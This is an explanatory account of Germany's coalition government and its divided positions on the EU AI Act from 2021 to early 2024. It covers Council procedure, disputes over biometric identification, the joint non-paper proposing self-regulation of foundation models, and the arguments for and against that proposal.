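# The German government's divided position on the EU AI Act, 2021 to February 2024

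## How Berlin formed its position on the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Member state governments negotiated over the proposal in the Council, the EU institution where they vote on laws, and then with the European Parliament. From December 2021, Germany was governed by the "traffic-light" coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and pro-business Free Democrats (FDP). The coalition supported a European law on AI, but its ministries disagreed about parts of the content, mainly facial recognition in public places and the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. In January 2024, an FDP minister was still withholding his agreement from a deal that Parliament and the Council had reached in December.

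### The law and its route through Brussels

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates. It bans some uses, including social scoring (grading people by their behaviour) and systems that manipulate users or exploit their weaknesses, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the December 2023 deal. The next category is high-risk systems, which could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An annex to the law lists the areas of use that count as high-risk. Providers of these systems must, among other things, set up and test a risk management system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including quality of service requirements*. Certain systems also have transparency duties whatever their risk class. Deepfakes, for instance, must carry a label. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7%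 of worldwide turnover.

The AI Act follows the model of product safety law, which attaches duties to a product and the setting in which people use it. The German government relied on that logic in August 2023, when it answered questions from the Left Party in the Bundestag document *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (2023). The government wrote that it would not be appropriate to class generative AI as high-risk across the board, since the law was meant to regulate high-risk AI only in particular areas. A model that can serve hundreds of purposes fits awkwardly into such a scheme, which is one reason foundation models, as people then called these systems, became so contentious.

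The Commission proposes an EU law of this kind, and the Council and the Parliament each work out a position on it. In the Council, groups of national officials do the detailed work. Süß (2026) puts the number of groups at about 150 in *Merz’ European Policy-making*, a study for the French institute Ifri. They pass the text up to COREPER, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, which prepares the ministers' meetings. The ministers then adopt a "general approach", which is their mandate for the trilogue. In the trilogue, Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate a final text behind closed doors. Ministers adopted the general approach on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022).

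In trilogues, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates on behalf of all the member states. It collects a mandate from the other governments beforehand and checks the outcome with them afterwards. A government can therefore influence the result mainly by helping to shape the mandate and by accepting or rejecting the outcome. Spain held the presidency in December 2023, when a member of the German parliament asked who had negotiated for Germany. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the Economy Ministry, explained that Spain had. The *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of the Bundestag's digital committee, records the exchange.

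Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, but nobody in Berlin yet had a complete written text. One became public only on 22 January 2024, according to *Veröffentlichung des finalen Textes des AI Act* (2024) by the KI Bundesverband, the German association of AI companies. COREPER voted eleven days later. The Parliament still had to approve the law after that, and time was short. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a department head in the Justice Ministry, told the digital committee that the outgoing Parliament would hold its last session around the beginning of April, and that a law that missed it would have to wait for the next Parliament. Ministers formally adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024).

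### One vote for three parties

Each government takes a single position in the Council, so German ministries must agree before their diplomats can speak. The ministry in charge of a subject drafts an instruction. A coordinating ministry then clears it with the others and sends it to the German mission in Brussels. The Economy Ministry is the coordinator for the internal market and related subjects, which the first of COREPER's two formations prepares. The AI Act followed this route, and the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022) passed from the first formation of COREPER to the telecommunications ministers. The Economy Ministry, which shared the lead on the Act, therefore also had to bring the other ministries together.

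In France, a secretariat under the prime minister can settle disputes between ministries over EU business. Süß finds no equivalent in Berlin, where each ministry protects its independence and the programme of the party that runs it. The chancellor may set the general line, but Olaf Scholz (SPD) seldom did so on European questions. An exception was in September 2023, when he overrode the Greens on EU asylum rules. Without such an intervention, Germany enters a reservation, telling its partners that it is still examining the matter, and hopes to agree later.

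If the government cannot agree on a position, Germany usually abstains, which is known in Brussels as the "German vote". *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union*, by the Münster political scientist Andreas Wimmel, tests whether this reputation is deserved, using 1,358 Council decisions made by qualified majority between 2010 and 2023. Germany voted no 28 times and abstained 35 times. Its approval rate of 95.4% ranked 24th among 28 states, while France backed 99.8% of the laws. Wimmel interprets a no vote as usually meaning that a government failed to get its way in Brussels, and an abstention as meaning that it failed to agree at home. Coalition agreements commonly require an abstention in that case. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote, since only yes votes count towards the majority.

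Wimmel expected Germany to abstain less often. It has the largest population and therefore the heaviest vote, its governing parties are all pro-European, and countries with more fragmented parliaments, such as Belgium, abstained less. He suspects that German coalition partners disagree more about how far the state should regulate than about Europe itself, but concedes that this does not explain why other mixed coalitions abstain less. Telecommunications ministers handled the AI Act, and in their field, unlike those where Germany often abstained, it had voted yes every time.

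Voting records don't show every German dispute, because the Council normally votes only once a majority is safe. A dispute that delays a law or wins a late concession can therefore be recorded as an ordinary yes. This happened with the ban on new combustion-engine cars from 2035. Negotiators had finished the law in autumn 2022, and the last vote, in March 2023, looked like a formality until Volker Wissing, the FDP minister for transport and digital affairs, demanded an exception for synthetic fuels. The Council presidency took the vote off the agenda, the Commission offered a concession, and Germany voted in favour. The coalition did abstain on other laws. Table.Media's *German Vote* (2024) lists the directives on supply chains and platform work and the regulation on forced labour.

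The phrase also covers a less visible problem, which Lucas Guttenberg of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, considers just as typical. In *EU coordination* (2025), he writes that the German representative can often speak only late in the talks because Berlin has not made up its mind. The AI Act partly fits this description, but Germany did have a position in time for the general approach. Its ambassador backed the text in November 2022, although Berlin still hoped for changes, as Table.Media reported in *AI Act still about details* (2022). At the ministers' meeting in December, Germany voted yes and attached a statement that referred to its written comments of 8 November. The government later said it based its position in the trilogue on the general approach, read together with that statement.

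The government was slower to settle newer questions. At the end of August 2023, about two months into the trilogue, it told the Bundestag that its ministries were still discussing whether providers of generative AI should have to disclose their use of copyrighted training data, as the Parliament wanted. It was also still examining what to require of generative AI in general.

### Who was responsible for what

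The Economy Ministry and the Justice Ministry shared the lead on the AI Act, as the government confirmed in a reply to the Bundestag. Robert Habeck of the Greens, who was also vice-chancellor, headed the Economy Ministry, and Marco Buschmann of the FDP headed the Justice Ministry. Brantner told the digital committee that although people always said the coalition did nothing but quarrel, cooperation with the Justice Ministry on this subject had worked extremely well.

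The Interior Ministry under Nancy Faeser (SPD) had to consider how the Act would affect the police. The public record contains little about the ministry's part in the talks, but P20, a programme to modernise police computer systems, shows why it had an interest. P20 included four AI projects, and in August 2023 the government thought the Act would probably class some of them as high-risk.

Two other ministries led on the AI Act within the German government, but Wissing's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (the Digital Ministry) represented Germany in the Telecommunications Council, which handled the Act. There it presented the position that the whole government had agreed.

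The later conflict did not fully follow party lines either. In most of the coalition's European disputes that Süß describes, the FDP opposed the SPD, the Greens or both. On the AI Act, the FDP-led Justice Ministry had helped lead the negotiations from the start, while the FDP-led Digital Ministry resisted the result. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported that the Economy and Justice Ministries announced Germany's support when Wissing gave way. Habeck and Buschmann both welcomed the vote in an Economy Ministry press release (BMWK, 2024).

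Reinhard Brandl, a member of the opposition CDU/CSU, openly complained about this division of labour in the digital committee on 13 December 2023, five days after the trilogue deal. The committee had first questioned Brantner and Meyer-Cabri about the Act, then heard Wissing report on his ministry's general plans. Brandl told Wissing that the session had just shown why Germany was slow in digital matters: the Economy and Justice Ministries had discussed the AI Act with the committee, and the Digital Ministry and its minister had played no part. He liked what Wissing had told the press about the law but had no impression that any of it had entered the negotiations.

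Wissing rejected this and called the AI Act a particularly poor example. He said that he and his ministry had played an important role. He had represented the government in the G7 and G20, and had personally proposed that the G7 digital ministers draw up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, partly to prepare for the talks on the Act. He said Germany had stated its position clearly in the Telecommunications Council the week before. He saw no friction or delay, because the government settled its position during the talks rather than at the last minute, as it did in some other fields.

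The Bundestag minutes and the government's other statements don't fully support either Brandl's account or Wissing's. Brandl had some reason to think Wissing was marginal, since most of Wissing's examples concerned the G7 and only his appearance in the Telecommunications Council concerned the Act directly. But Brandl overstated his case. Earlier that afternoon, a member of the far-right AfD had quoted Wissing as saying that getting the law right mattered most. Brantner agreed, and Meyer-Cabri added that Wissing had been speaking for the entire government. Meyer-Cabri also said that no single ministry had drafted the November paper on foundation models, which Germany wrote with France and Italy, and that it was the government's paper. Wissing claimed that Berlin had a clear position early, but the August reply on generative AI is evidence against this, and his own ministry held up Germany's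 agreement in the weeks that followed.

Maik Außendorf of the Greens disagreed with Brandl and said he was glad that several ministries had digital expertise. A year earlier, the digital ministers of the German states (Digitalministertreffen) had also criticised the federal government's performance in their resolution of 12 December 2022, *Positionierung der Länder gegenüber der geplanten KI-Verordnung der Europäischen Union*. They appealed to Berlin to negotiate in the Council with more commitment and a clear focus on conditions that favour innovation, to take a more central part in shaping the law, and to strengthen its coordinating role.

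The ministers worried that German companies were falling behind, noting that only 11% used AI, and only 7% of small and medium-sized ones. They thought the draft's definition of AI was too broad and preferred one like the OECD's. They wanted regulators to judge high risk by a system's purpose and the likelihood of harm, not by its sector alone. They opposed requiring outside certification for more AI systems because they considered it too expensive for small firms, and they asked for a research exemption and more room for supervised trials. But they supported a compulsory notice telling consumers when they are dealing with AI, and they wanted safeguards for general-purpose models that could be put to high-risk uses.

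The appeal came six days after ministers adopted the Council's text, but it could still influence how Germany acted during the trilogue.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act. |
| December 2021 | The traffic-light coalition takes office in Berlin. |
| 18 November 2022 | COREPER backs the Council presidency's text, with Germany's support. |
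| 6 December 2022 | The Telecommunications Council adopts its general approach unanimously. Germany attaches a statement. |
| 12 December 2022 | The digital ministers of the German states call for a more committed federal line. |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, and the trilogue begins. |
| November 2023 | Germany, France and Italy circulate a joint non-paper (an informal position paper) on foundation models. |
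| 6–8 December 2023 | The last round of the trilogue ends in a provisional agreement. |
| 13 December 2023 | The Bundestag's digital committee questions the Economy and Justice Ministries, then Wissing. |
| 22 January 2024 | The text of the agreement becomes public. |
| 30 January 2024 | The Economy and Justice Ministries announce that Germany will vote yes. |
| 2 February 2024 | The member states approve the text in COREPER, Germany included. |

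## Biometric surveillance: the coalition's promise and Germany's line in Brussels

The coalition parties committed themselves on facial recognition before they took office, in the coalition agreement they presented on 24 November 2021. In the part on digital policy, they backed the AI Act and wrote that European law was to rule out "biometric recognition in public spaces". In the part on domestic security, they rejected blanket video surveillance and "the use of biometric capture for surveillance purposes", and added that people should have a right to anonymity in public spaces and on the internet. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), the state's data protection authority, listed the rejection of video surveillance and biometric capture among the coalition's plans for security law, next to a review of existing surveillance powers.

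The difference in wording became important later. The promise about EU law depends on where the recognition happens and obliged the government to seek a ban in Brussels, while the rejection of surveillance depends on what the police are doing and does not mention EU law. If a detective compares a station camera's picture of an unknown suspect with a police database, the promise about EU law covers the case on a plain reading, because the suspect was in a public space. But the detective could object that she is investigating a crime rather than keeping people under surveillance.

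Campaigners read the passages together as a call for a complete ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, helped lead a campaign against facial recognition in public. Its article *New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) described the passages as the strongest commitments in Europe so far. In the same article, Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, welcomed the agreement but wanted binding law to follow.

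The AI Act uses the term "remote biometric identification" for recognising people at a distance by comparing biometric data, such as their faces, with a database. The Council draft that Germany commented on in September 2022 distinguished between real-time and retrospective identification. Real-time systems capture a face, compare it and identify the person without significant delay, while retrospective systems work on existing pictures or footage. The German dispute was mostly about retrospective identification.

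### A full ban, or room for the police

On 8 November 2022, with the Council close to its general approach, 24 civil society organisations wrote to the German government. In the open letter, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (2022), they welcomed the promise about EU law and made four objections to the Council's draft:

- The ban covered only real-time identification.
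- It bound only law enforcement agencies and those acting for them. Other authorities and private companies could carry on, and the organisations found no such limit in the coalition agreement.
- The draft listed exceptions that, in their view, largely undermined the ban.
- The Act would not apply where a member state invoked national security, which could open the way to mass surveillance.

The organisations called the ban a central promise of the coalition and asked the government to argue for it again in the Council.

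The Interior Ministry, by contrast, wanted weaker limits on remote biometric identification and looser rules for police and migration authorities that use AI, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How the German government decided not to protect people against the risks of AI* (2022). AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, relied on unnamed sources in government and parliament and opposed such exemptions itself, so its account is weaker evidence than the government's own papers. But the account is plausible, given the AI projects in the police programme P20.

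German police already used retrospective identification. After the New Year's Eve riots in Berlin at the end of 2022, investigators could compare pictures of unknown suspects with police records, according to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence*, an article first published in German in the newspaper nd. State police forces run such searches in a Federal Criminal Police Office database with facial images of 3.6 million people. An EU ban covering recorded material could have ended this practice.

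The government's agreed line lay between the two demands. It wanted EU law to ban real-time identification in public spaces but not to rule out retrospective identification, for example when the police evaluate evidence. Basic Thinking, a German technology blog, quoted this position from written comments that Germany sent to the Council. The comments are dated 8 November 2022, the same day as the open letter.

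### How the line took shape

In March 2022, Christian Meyer-Seitz, who headed a department in the Justice Ministry, had described the German position quite differently, telling the Bundestag's digital committee that Germany would refrain from using AI for remote biometric identification. The planned Act would permit it for some purposes, such as finding missing children or countering terrorist attacks, but a member state would first have to authorise it in national law. Table.Media's report of the session did not mention a distinction between real-time and retrospective use. The parties had promised in their coalition agreement to seek a ban for the whole EU, so Meyer-Seitz's assurance, which covered only Germany, was already narrower in that respect.

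Table.Media also reported that Germany wanted an extra chapter in the Act for security agencies. The nd article described a broader demand to take authorities' use of AI out of the regulation entirely and govern it by a separate law. Either way, police and migration authorities would have had their own rules. The ministries could agree to this for different reasons, since separate rules might be stricter or more lenient than the general ones.

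By September the government still had no common position on biometrics. In a reply to the CDU/CSU at the start of that month, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2022) called the coalition agreement decisive for its view of the Act and quoted the promise about EU law. Asked specifically about biometrics, it said only that ministries were still agreeing their position. Germany's written comments to its partners, which the Council circulated on 19 September, contain the same reservation twice. Germany also asked there whether the exclusion of border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces" should move from the recitals, the law's explanatory introduction, into its articles, which would have given the exclusion more legal weight.

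The position followed in October, according to Euractiv's *Tech Brief* (2023), a newsletter from a Brussels news outlet that obtained the comments. Germany repeated its points in November and in an internal government paper of 2 December, shared with the Bundestag. By then the Council had little time left. Its working group discussed the last compromise draft on 25 October and 8 November, according to a Council note, and COREPER backed the result on 18 November.

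In its comments of 8 November, Germany asked for more police powers, but it also wanted stricter rules than the Council on several other uses of AI. Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act, biometrics use*, which summarises Euractiv's reporting, reports that Germany wanted to ban AI that replaces judges in assessing whether someone will commit or repeat a crime. Germany also wanted to stop authorities from using lie detectors and emotion recognition, and to prohibit systems that monitor employees' performance. According to the nd article, it also wanted to ban AI scoring of debtors and applicants for social housing, because these people particularly need protection.

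Germany was much more likely seeking a ban on lie detectors than an exemption for them, though press accounts differ. The English version of the nd article says Germany wanted them "completely excluded from the regulation", which sounds like an exemption. But a ban matches Biometric Update's account, and Euractiv placed Germany much closer to the Parliament than to the Council on emotion recognition and predictive policing.

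Germany also asked for member states to be free to set their own rules on AI in the workplace. *KI-Verordnung der EU* (2023), a paper by the German trade union confederation (DGB), quotes Germany's comments that specific national rules must be possible to protect workers' fundamental rights, health and safety. The DGB, which had proposed such a clause itself, welcomed this but noted that the Council had not accepted the clause.

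Germany attached a three-sentence statement to its approval on 6 December. In the statement, which the Council of the European Union circulated in advance, Germany saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects" but did not mention biometrics. Its detailed position on biometrics was in its comments of 8 November, which were not public until Digitalcourage, a civil rights group from Bielefeld, published them in January 2023.

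This allowed opposite accounts of what Germany had done. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) counted Germany as dissenting from the Council's weaker ban, though Germany had voted for it. Digitalcourage accused the government of breaking its promise. Both accounts had some basis, because Germany wanted a stricter ban on real-time identification than the Council adopted but opposed an EU ban on retrospective identification.

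### Did the coalition break its promise?

In the summer of 2023, the Left Party asked the government how it justified departing from the coalition agreement by supporting retrospective identification. The government replied, in a Bundestag document of 31 August, that it had not departed from the agreement, which rejected "biometric capture for surveillance purposes". It said Germany had only taken the position that EU law should not rule out retrospective identification, for instance in evaluating evidence. Any use by the German state, it added, would need a legal basis compatible with the constitution, like every other investigative measure.

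This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the coalition had endorsed surveillance. Looking for one suspect in footage of a crime is narrower than tracking everyone who passes a camera, and leaving a practice to national law still allows a country to ban it. The government also said it was taking warnings from European data protection authorities into account.

But the reply left out the promise about EU law, which the government had quoted a year earlier as decisive. In the coalition agreement, the parties had written that biometric recognition in public spaces was "europarechtlich auszuschließen" (to be excluded under European law), with no exception for recorded material. In August 2023 the government contradicted this by describing its position on retrospective identification as "nicht europarechtlich auszuschließen" (not to be excluded under European law).

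The government could have argued that "recognition in public spaces" meant only live recognition, since detectives study old footage at a desk. It did not argue this in its reply, and the argument has a weakness, because people whom the police identify from a recording of a public square still lose their anonymity in that square, even if a week later. So the charge is justified with respect to the promise about EU law. Whether Germany also went against its rejection of surveillance depended on how it would use the technology.

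The Left Party also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between real-time and retrospective use, because the draft relied on terms such as "near real-time". The government considered the definition clear enough when read with a recital against evading the ban through short delays, and expected courts to settle any remaining questions. It avoided the question of whether it supported a clause, later central to the final law, that let member states authorise real-time identification themselves.

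### The final rules

In the last round of the trilogue, in December 2023, the Parliament wanted to require court approval for any retrospective analysis of video footage. The Council wanted to class such analysis as high-risk but otherwise allow it, according to the list of Council demands that Henning published in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Germany shared the Council's position on this point, and the outcome was closer to that position than to the Parliament's.

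Article 5 of the AI Act bans real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing persons and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it against a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third exception allows them to find or identify people suspected of one of 16 kinds of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Council's December list had also included computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.

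A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in urgent cases the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. But these exceptions have no effect in a member state until it passes a law permitting them, and it may allow fewer uses or none. A German government that wanted no real-time identification would therefore not need to legislate.

Article 26(10) sets different rules for retrospective identification. Police who use it to search for a particular suspect or convicted person must request approval from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The article forbids police from using it in an untargeted way without any link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person,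 and from taking a decision that harms someone solely because of a match. Member states can pass stricter laws. In January 2024, Svenja Hahn, an FDP member of the European Parliament, objected to the lack of a firm requirement for court approval, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*.

All four objections in the November 2022 letter still apply to the final Act. The ban covers only real-time identification, applies only to law enforcement, and has exceptions. The Act also excludes national security. The next table compares Germany's 2022 demands with the result.

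| Germany's demand in 2022 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ban real-time identification in public spaces | Ban for law enforcement, with three exceptions that need national legislation |
| No EU ban on retrospective identification | No general ban; high-risk rules and the conditions in Article 26(10) |
| Ban lie detectors and emotion recognition by authorities | Ban on emotion recognition only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; police use is high-risk |
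| Ban AI that replaces judges in predicting crime or reoffending | Ban on predicting individuals' crimes solely from profiling or personality traits; other such assessments are high-risk |
| Ban systems that monitor employees' performance | No general ban; high-risk |
| Allow national rules to protect workers | Member states may adopt rules more favourable to workers |

The limits on retrospective identification, which are part of the high-risk rules, may take effect later than the planned date of August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, and COREPER confirmed a compromise on the amendments on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

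### What Germany did with its freedom

On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act, 17 organisations asked the Bundestag to ban all remote biometric identification in Germany. AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024) argued that since the coalition had been unable to obtain a full ban in Brussels, it should now keep its promise through national law. The Act expressly allowed national bans on both real-time and retrospective identification. The letter's signatories included Amnesty International, the Catholic charity Caritas, a federation of football fans' legal aid groups and LOAD, an association for liberal internet policy.

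German policy moved the other way that same year, mainly towards searching the internet for faces. Friedo de Vries, the head of Lower Saxony's state criminal police office, wanted police to be able to search online for suspects who faced more than a year in prison. He conceded that this had no legal basis, according to Biometric Update's *Police set facial recognition on collision course with AI Act in Germany*. The idea had gained attention after journalists used face-search software to find traces of Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction.

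The traffic-light coalition then introduced a bill to let police compare biometric data with images on the internet. It failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, as the Bundestag's research service notes. The bill is harder to reconcile with the coalition agreement than the 2022 comments are. The government could still call such searches investigation rather than surveillance, but the passage of the agreement that rejected surveillance also promised anonymity on the internet.

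The CDU/CSU and SPD, who formed the next government, kept the plan for biometric matching in their coalition agreement of May 2025, and draft laws on new digital powers for the police followed in June. The ban on real-time identification does not cover these searches, because online spaces do not count as publicly accessible spaces under the Act. But Article 5 also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Searching the web for one face normally requires an index of many faces, so the police would have to find a way to search without such a database.

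Policing is largely a matter for the federal states, and police in Frankfurt have used live facial recognition since summer 2025, according to a Bundestag document of 2026. In April 2026, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann assessed new federal drafts on biometric matching for AlgorithmWatch. They considered the proposed powers contrary to EU law and the constitution, and called on the government to withdraw the drafts and ban biometric mass recognition by public and private bodies. One of the drafts came from the Justice Ministry. Four years earlier, an official from that ministry had told the Bundestag that Germany would refrain from remote biometric identification.

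## Foundation models: the case for self-regulation and the case against

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad mass of data and can be adapted to many tasks. According to the law firm CMS, such models entered the draft Act only with the Parliament's version of June 2023, after the success of generative AI tools. The Parliament wanted rules for these models regardless of their use. European business leaders objected that same month in an open letter, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), warning that the law would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

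In its August 2023 reply to the Left Party, the German government told the Bundestag that it did not currently regard foundation models as high-risk systems, because they lack the specific purpose that would put them on the law's list of high-risk uses. It noted that the Council's general approach already dealt with their risks by regulating "general-purpose AI systems", while the Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying models. It said that any requirements for generative AI should be proportionate and workable for every firm between the developer and the final user, and should not discourage European developers. The government was still reviewing the matter as autumn began, and had not settled on an alternative to the approach it objected to.

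### The tiered approach and its breakdown

The Commission suggested a compromise during the talks of 2 and 3 October. All foundation models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and some would face heavier duties such as outside audits, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). The Spanish Council presidency expanded this into three tiers for the round on 24 October:

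- All foundation models would have transparency duties.
- "Very capable" models would have further duties. The amount of computing power used to train a model would decide whether it belonged here.
- Widely used general-purpose systems would also have extra duties, depending on their number of users.

On 7 November Spain added a supervision plan under which the Commission alone would enforce certain duties on foundation models and could demand access to a model, according to the law firm Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

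The compromise collapsed within days. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that France, Germany and several other governments opposed the tiers. On 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), the Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early because they saw nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room, he would have given the law at most a 10% chance.

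Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* called the three largest countries' behaviour a sudden U-turn. This is only partly fair to Germany. The government had argued in August that risk depends on purpose, and it had not committed to tiers. But it had let talks on a compromise continue for a month before rejecting it.

On 15 November members of the Bundestag's digital committee asked the government what it wanted instead. Anna Christmann, the Green-led Economy Ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, said the government's position was very clear (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung*, 2023). She said the law should distinguish between developing a model and applying it, and that applications belonged in the core of the AI Act. For development, the government wanted rules on transparency and some general information,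 and she saw common ground with the Parliament on this.

Christmann's answer is good evidence that others besides the FDP wanted light rules for models. Brantner later told the committee that the joint initiative began at a meeting in Rome between Christmann's minister, Habeck, and his French and Italian counterparts.

### What the three governments proposed

By 19 November the press had the text of the joint non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). In it, the governments of Italy, France and Germany welcomed the AI Act as a whole and wrote that it should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", since the risks lay in how people applied AI systems. They therefore accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning products people can use for specific purposes, but wanted to treat the underlying models separately.

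For foundation models, the governments rejected "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow the principles for advanced AI that the G7 had drawn up in its Hiroshima process. The governments also opposed dividing the models into two tiers, so the same regime would cover every model, large or small.

Developers would have to publish a model card, a document describing what a model does and where it fails. The three governments gave examples of what a card might contain: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, known limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model produce harmful or unwanted output. The details would follow best practice among developers.

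An "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could report breaches to the body, which should make suspected violations public where transparency required it. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could set up sanctions after studying the failures and the likely effects of a penalty.

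In the phrase "mandatory self-regulation", "mandatory" referred to the duty to publish a model card, which the governments called "the mandatory element" of their scheme. "Self-regulation" meant that the industry would largely decide what went into the card and how safe a model had to be. A developer that published no card would break a rule, but at first it would risk only bad publicity. Releasing a dangerous model might break no rule if the developer published a thorough card about it. The governments added to the confusion by citing Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with codes of conduct that companies adopt voluntarily.

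### The case for self-regulation

The best argument for the proposal was that nobody yet knew how to write good rules for models. There was no accepted definition of a "very capable" model and no settled method for testing one. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, backed the non-paper and argued that a model's size does not measure its risk, and that a developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of everything others build on its model. A code is also easier to revise than a law, which matters when the technology changes every few months. Critics could reply that some dangers are already present when the developer releases a model, for example if it will answer requests for help with an attack. They could also reply that a law can require testing without prescribing the methods.

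The second argument concerned European companies. Brandl of the CDU/CSU told the digital committee that 73% of large models came from the United States and 15% from China. He thought asking how Europe could get more models was more useful than asking how to regulate the few it had. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* supports this worry on economic grounds, arguing that applying every duty to every developer could slow innovation and strengthen firms that already lead, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

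But this is an argument for tiers, which put the heaviest duties on the most powerful models and spare the rest. The three governments opposed tiers and did not explain this in the non-paper. Their position makes sense if they hoped that European firms would soon build models large enough to reach the upper tier, or if they feared that a threshold would catch the wrong models. Small European developers were evidently not the only ones who wanted codes. In an October position paper, Google (2023) had asked for voluntary codes or similar forums to settle which models were in scope and what their developers should do, though it accepted that the Act should name the new risks as an objective.

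The third argument was international. At the end of October the G7 had published the code of conduct that Wissing had proposed. In December he told the committee that the code was the right approach because it created equal conditions for companies in different countries, and because countries could control AI's safety risks only globally. If the EU copied the code, it would not give developers a reason to go elsewhere. Yet the code was voluntary, and it included identifying and reducing risks before release, which is more than a model card requires. The United States was also adding binding rules. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

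### The case against

Jascha Bareis criticized the proposal in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). He considered it little more than a declaration of ethical principles, without external checks or sanctions, and asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. He pointed out that companies had published ethical guidelines for years, which had served to keep legislation away.

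Bareis overstated this a little, since the three governments provided for a body that could check model cards and for possible sanctions later. But the body only "could" check them, and checking a card is different from testing a model. A regulator that relies on a developer's own account of its red-teaming cannot find what the developer missed or left out. Sanctions would also have come only after repeated breaches, an observation period, an impact assessment and, presumably, new legislation.

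Opponents also argued that self-regulation could shift the burden from model developers to those who use their models. For example, a tool for sorting job applications is high-risk under the Act. A small company that builds one on someone else's model must therefore deal with bias, even if the bias comes from training data it has never seen. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act Foundation Models From Gridlock to Go Ahead* warned that small firms might have to fix flaws built into a model from the start, and that some would be unable to. Bareis made the same point about public agencies.

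The three governments had a partial answer, because a model card would describe a model's limits and biases, which would help a small firm choose between models. But the card would not repair the model, and it would help little if every available model had the same defect. This seems to me the most serious weakness of the proposal, because it was meant to help European business, and far more European companies build on foundation models than develop them.

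On 28 November, AI experts warned the German government in a letter that a law that left out foundation models would be a "historic failure", Bareis reports. Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, according to Table.Media. In Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*, writers and translators told Olaf Scholz, Habeck and Wissing that they were dismayed by Germany's new position. The non-paper did not mention copyright.

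### Did Aleph Alpha and Mistral shape the position?

Many critics believed that the governments were protecting two companies, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist whom the British government had chosen to chair an international expert panel on AI, reportedly accused them of this. The independent member Joana Cotar raised the accusation with Christmann on 15 November. Christmann replied that the government wanted a quick agreement and the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe, and that it had no other position. She confirmed that helping European developers was a motive but did not say whether any company had asked for the policy.

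Some of the lobbying was public. Mistral complained loudly about the cost of complying with the Act, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company. France and Germany argued that home-grown firms such as Mistral would suffer, the IAPP reported. The main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach, Table.Media reported on 17 November, just before the non-paper surfaced.

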